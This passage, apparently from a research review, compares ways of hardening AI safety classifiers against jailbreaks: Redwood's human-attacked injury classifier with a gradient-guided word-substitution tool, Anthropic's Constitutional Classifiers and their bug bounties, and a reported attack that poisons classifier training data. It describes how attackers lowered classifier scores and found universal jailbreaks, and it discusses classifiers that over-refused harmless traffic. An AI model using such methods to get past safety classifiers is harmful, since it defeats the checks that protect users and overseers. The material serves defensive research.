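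Rapid Response writes 1,000 copies of each attack strategy regardless of how strong the guard is, and it never queries the guard while writing them. The fine-tuning is a single pass through 10,000 to 12,000 prompts. The method can't supply the first attack, so a strategy that nobody notices never enters the training set. Peng and colleagues point out that the method suits cases where each failure does little damage, but is inadequate alone if one harmful answer could be catastrophic.

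Generating many training examples from a few also reproduces any fault in the originals. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. They also report that an attacker who corrupts about 1% of the training data by submitting jailbreaks can make the retrained classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks with a chosen feature.

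WARD doesn't depend on outsiders for its examples, but its attacker writes only the kinds of injection that Gemini treats as convincing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may not stop invisible changes to a page's pixels. Real injections also differ from those the model writes. WARD instructs its attacker to match the page's language, but in 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' examples, most of which come from live websites, the injection and the page share no language.

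Collecting real attacks at scale would fill some of these gaps. Chen and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter detector on attacked pages paired with clean copies. It raised false alarms on 1.35% of benign pages in HTML form, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra prompted to do the same job. But they started from pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, and three language models then voted on which to keep. Attacks that all of those filters missed are absent from both the training data and the test.

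## Classifiers tested by human attackers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and later Anthropic each paid people to search for failures in a safety classifier. People take much longer than language models, but they can change tactics when one stops working and judge for themselves whether a text is harmful. Language models used as attackers tend to repeat themselves, and someone still has to check that their texts are harmful.

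### Three rounds of attacks on an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to keep injuries out of fiction. A language model continued three sentences of fan fiction with a fourth, and the classifier blocked any new sentence that introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. The Redwood team chose this task because contractors without special training could recognise a failure. The classifier had 304 million parameters, and its first training set contained 166,210 labelled snippets, 10% of which included an injury.

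The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05, if they believed it still described an injury. This round added 1,492 snippets to the training data.

In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the current classifier accepted as harmless. This filter favours paraphrases that no longer describe an injury, since the classifier is right to accept those. Contractors found an injury in 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training set, compared with 46% of the handwritten examples. Copying labels from the originals would probably have mislabelled thousands of paraphrases.

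For the third round, the team built a tool that helps a person search. It highlights the words that most influence the classifier, using the size of the gradient of the score $s$ with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$:

$$\text{influence}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} s \rVert$$

When the user clicks on a token, the tool lists replacements that a language model rates as plausible in that position, sorted by how much each one lowers the classifier's score. Like GCG, the tool combines gradients with tests on the classifier, but a person picks the replacement and makes sure the text still describes an injury. In one recorded attack, 23 minutes of editing lowered a snippet's score from 0.67 to 0.002. The suggested words often made the text awkward, and repairing it by hand could undo much of the progress; one repair raised the score from 0.006 to 0.072. Contractors made 4,904 training snippets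 with the tool.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far and removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so every classifier had the same amount of data. The final training set was 11% adversarial. The researchers also trained every classifier, including the baseline, on slightly perturbed inputs, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. The experiment therefore measures what human attacks add to that method, but not the effect of the perturbations themselves.

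### Minutes per failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by dividing the time contractors spent attacking a classifier by the number of failures they found. These are the averages, with 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

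Adversarial training roughly doubled the time per failure, whether or not contractors had the tool. If failures turn up at a constant rate, with an average of $m$ minutes per failure, the chance of finding one within $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

With the tool, a contractor who gave up after 10 minutes would break the baseline 54% of the time and the final classifier 32%. An hour would raise those chances to 99% and 90%. The final classifier is an improvement, but it helps mainly against attackers who give up quickly.

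Attackers needed more time to find each failure with every round, so training on handwritten examples and paraphrases gave some protection against attacks made with the tool. But each round added to the earlier training data, so the experiment can't show which kind of example was most useful for the effort it took to produce. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that they exploited existing weaknesses rather than new ones created by the training.

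Many of the remaining failures were debatable. A researcher rated the injuries in ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled, and found them somewhat milder for the later classifiers. The worst of the ten against the final classifier merely implied that a character's father had died. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. They could not answer "unsure" because of a mistake in the instructions.

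The researchers also set a very strict threshold. The classifiers blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.002, including around a quarter of harmless ones. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a chatbot would be nearly useless if it refused a quarter of harmless requests.

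### Redwood's reassessment

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 new snippets in the test set, 2,447 had an injury, and each classifier missed two or three of them. Ziegler and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did no harm, but it shows no benefit either, and the test was too small to detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved miss rate, they would have needed about 57,000 injurious snippets per classifier, or more than two million ordinary snippets in total. Random sampling reveals little about rare failures, which is a good reason to use human attackers.

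But the contractors had not found the worst failures. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and got the classifier to accept a completion that begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and then rambles about camouflaged ships and spies.

The team had aimed for a classifier with no injurious failures that anyone could find. It later judged that it had fallen well short of this goal and that its original announcement had been too positive. It suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing tactics that worked.

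The classifier also seems to have been too small to learn the examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have labelled more than 99% of the held-out rewrites harmless, although contractors had labelled most of them injurious. Training had raised many of the scores above 0.002 but left them far below 0.5. For these reasons, the team did not consider the project good evidence that adversarial training fails. A larger classifier, more frequent updates and contractors rewarded for finding blatant injuries might have improved the result.

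Redwood had also tried to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreements were often false alarms by one classifier rather than misses by the other, and the texts were repetitive. Bukharin and colleagues later used disagreement between reward models more successfully.

### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic avoided having people write each example. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about which content is harmful and which is harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the harmless ones include school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

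A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, writes prompts that cover the rules and then writes responses to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. To vary the form of the texts but keep their content, automated augmentation then translates and paraphrases them, changes the instructions around them and puts them into the formats of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. Finally, the developers fine-tune one classifier to read prompts and another to score responses as the main model writes them.

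None of these steps involves searching for text that fools the classifier being trained. Some versions include attacks that a language model writes from descriptions of known jailbreaks, but these don't target the classifier either. They helped in Anthropic's prototype. Anthropic left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise. However, the developers revised the method when testing revealed weaknesses, so attacks on the classifiers influenced the training data indirectly.

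### Harmless examples and the threshold

The most informative ablation removed the data generated from the harmless rules but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text in the training set. Including the harmless-rule data improved robustness by more than 40% when false alarms were held to a fixed limit.

Training on harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because it lets the developer lower the threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier trained without these examples gives ordinary chemistry questions scores of up to 0.7. To avoid blocking them, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.7, which lets through a disguised request for a chemical weapon that scores 0.6. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the ordinary questions' scores to 0.2 or less and the attack still scores 0.6, the developer can set the threshold at 0.3 and catch the attack. Zhu and colleagues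 found that altered harmless texts reduced false alarms in toxicity classifiers, and here the same kind of improvement makes the classifier more robust to attacks.

Removing harmless text about subjects other than chemistry also made the classifiers worse, as did removing text about crimes that don't involve chemical weapons, which the classifiers should let through.

In a separate experiment using a quarter of the training data, Anthropic found that classifiers generally caught more attacks as the number of augmentations increased. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring the value of approximate adversarial examples, but Anthropic tested the classifiers on a prepared set of jailbreaks, not on new attacks against each one. Larger models and more training data also helped, so augmentation was only one of several reasons for the final performance.

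### Thousands of hours of attacks

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and an estimated 183 of them actively took part over two months. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The top reward was $15,000.

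None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, and its central estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would not rule out an average of one per 1,600 hours or so (at 95% confidence).

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a real product. A new version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and rules about chemical weapons only. It lowered the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% for the chatbot alone to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Specialists would notice the classifiers more, because the classifiers flagged 26%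 of a set of difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Most of this came from reading prompts. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so input made up 97% of what the classifiers processed.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No participant got through all eight in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The 339 participants who got through at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the demonstration.

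Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker couldn't know without trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could retrain them after observing an attack. Both conditions helped the attackers, but one success showed that the earlier result had not ruled out universal jailbreaks.

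### Newer versions

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems with new groups of paid attackers, who tried to get answers to eight questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five. Compute figures are relative to the "last-generation" system, which has separate classifiers for prompts and responses.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Compute | Ordinary traffic refused |
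|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and response read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system were universal jailbreaks, and their discoverers reported spending an average of 27 hours. The prototype had performed much better. The questions, models and attackers differed between the two tests, but the refusal rate had also fallen, from 44% for the prototype to less than 0.1%. Some of the prototype's apparent robustness probably came from refusing so much.

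The newest system starts with a linear probe, which computes a harm score from a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model has already computed these activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the main model's compute. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past them and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

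The newest system's lower vulnerability rate is encouraging, but it is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the newest and last-generation systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newest one about 15% of the time. Paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak in the system with a small and a larger classifier, but outside experts later found one, using considerable effort and automated tools. The newest system could have similar weaknesses.

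Anthropic made these improvements without training on stronger attacks. Reading prompts and responses together required no new training method, and the probe needed only about a quarter of the existing data. The newer training data may not be entirely synthetic, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on attacks by people whose attempts had never been used in training, which implies that other people's attempts had been.

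Anthropic has since published less that allows a comparison. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, it trained classifiers to separate four levels of cybersecurity risk, with a "safety margin" that deliberately blocks many harmless requests. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This figure measures protection against only one known technique. A classifier also protects only the conversations it runs on, and Constantin (2026) reported a large gap in coverage in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

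### Why the two results are hard to compare

Attackers beat Redwood's final classifier every 26 minutes, while Anthropic's prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, but the two teams defined failure differently. Redwood's attackers needed to get only one bad sentence past the classifier, while Anthropic's needed a single strategy that worked on ten questions. If a strategy had a 60% chance on each question and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed on all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real outcomes are not independent, but Anthropic's standard is still much harder for attackers to meet. Anthropic's prototype also failed when judged by single answers. More than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest.

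People who agree on a standard may still dispute whether a particular case meets it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that soon after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

The two groups of attackers also had different help and different tasks. Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score after every edit, and their tool suggested words that would lower it. Anthropic's participants knew how the system was built, but they had to get past the classifiers and also get a useful answer from the chatbot.

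Anthropic fine-tuned large language models to detect a narrow range of weapons information. Redwood's much smaller model had to detect any injury to any character, including implied injuries. Any of these differences could explain a large part of the gap, so the results don't show that synthetic examples are better than examples from human attackers.

Human-made attacks take much more labor to produce than synthetic ones. The 4,904 snippets that contractors made with Redwood's tool would have taken about 1,060 hours at 13 minutes each, although the looser threshold during training probably made them faster to produce. Anthropic could generate new data for a different kind of weapon by rewriting its rules. To find out what the human effort adds, researchers would have to train one copy of a large classifier on synthetic attacks and another on the same number of human-made attacks, match their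 false-alarm rates, and have the same people attack both.
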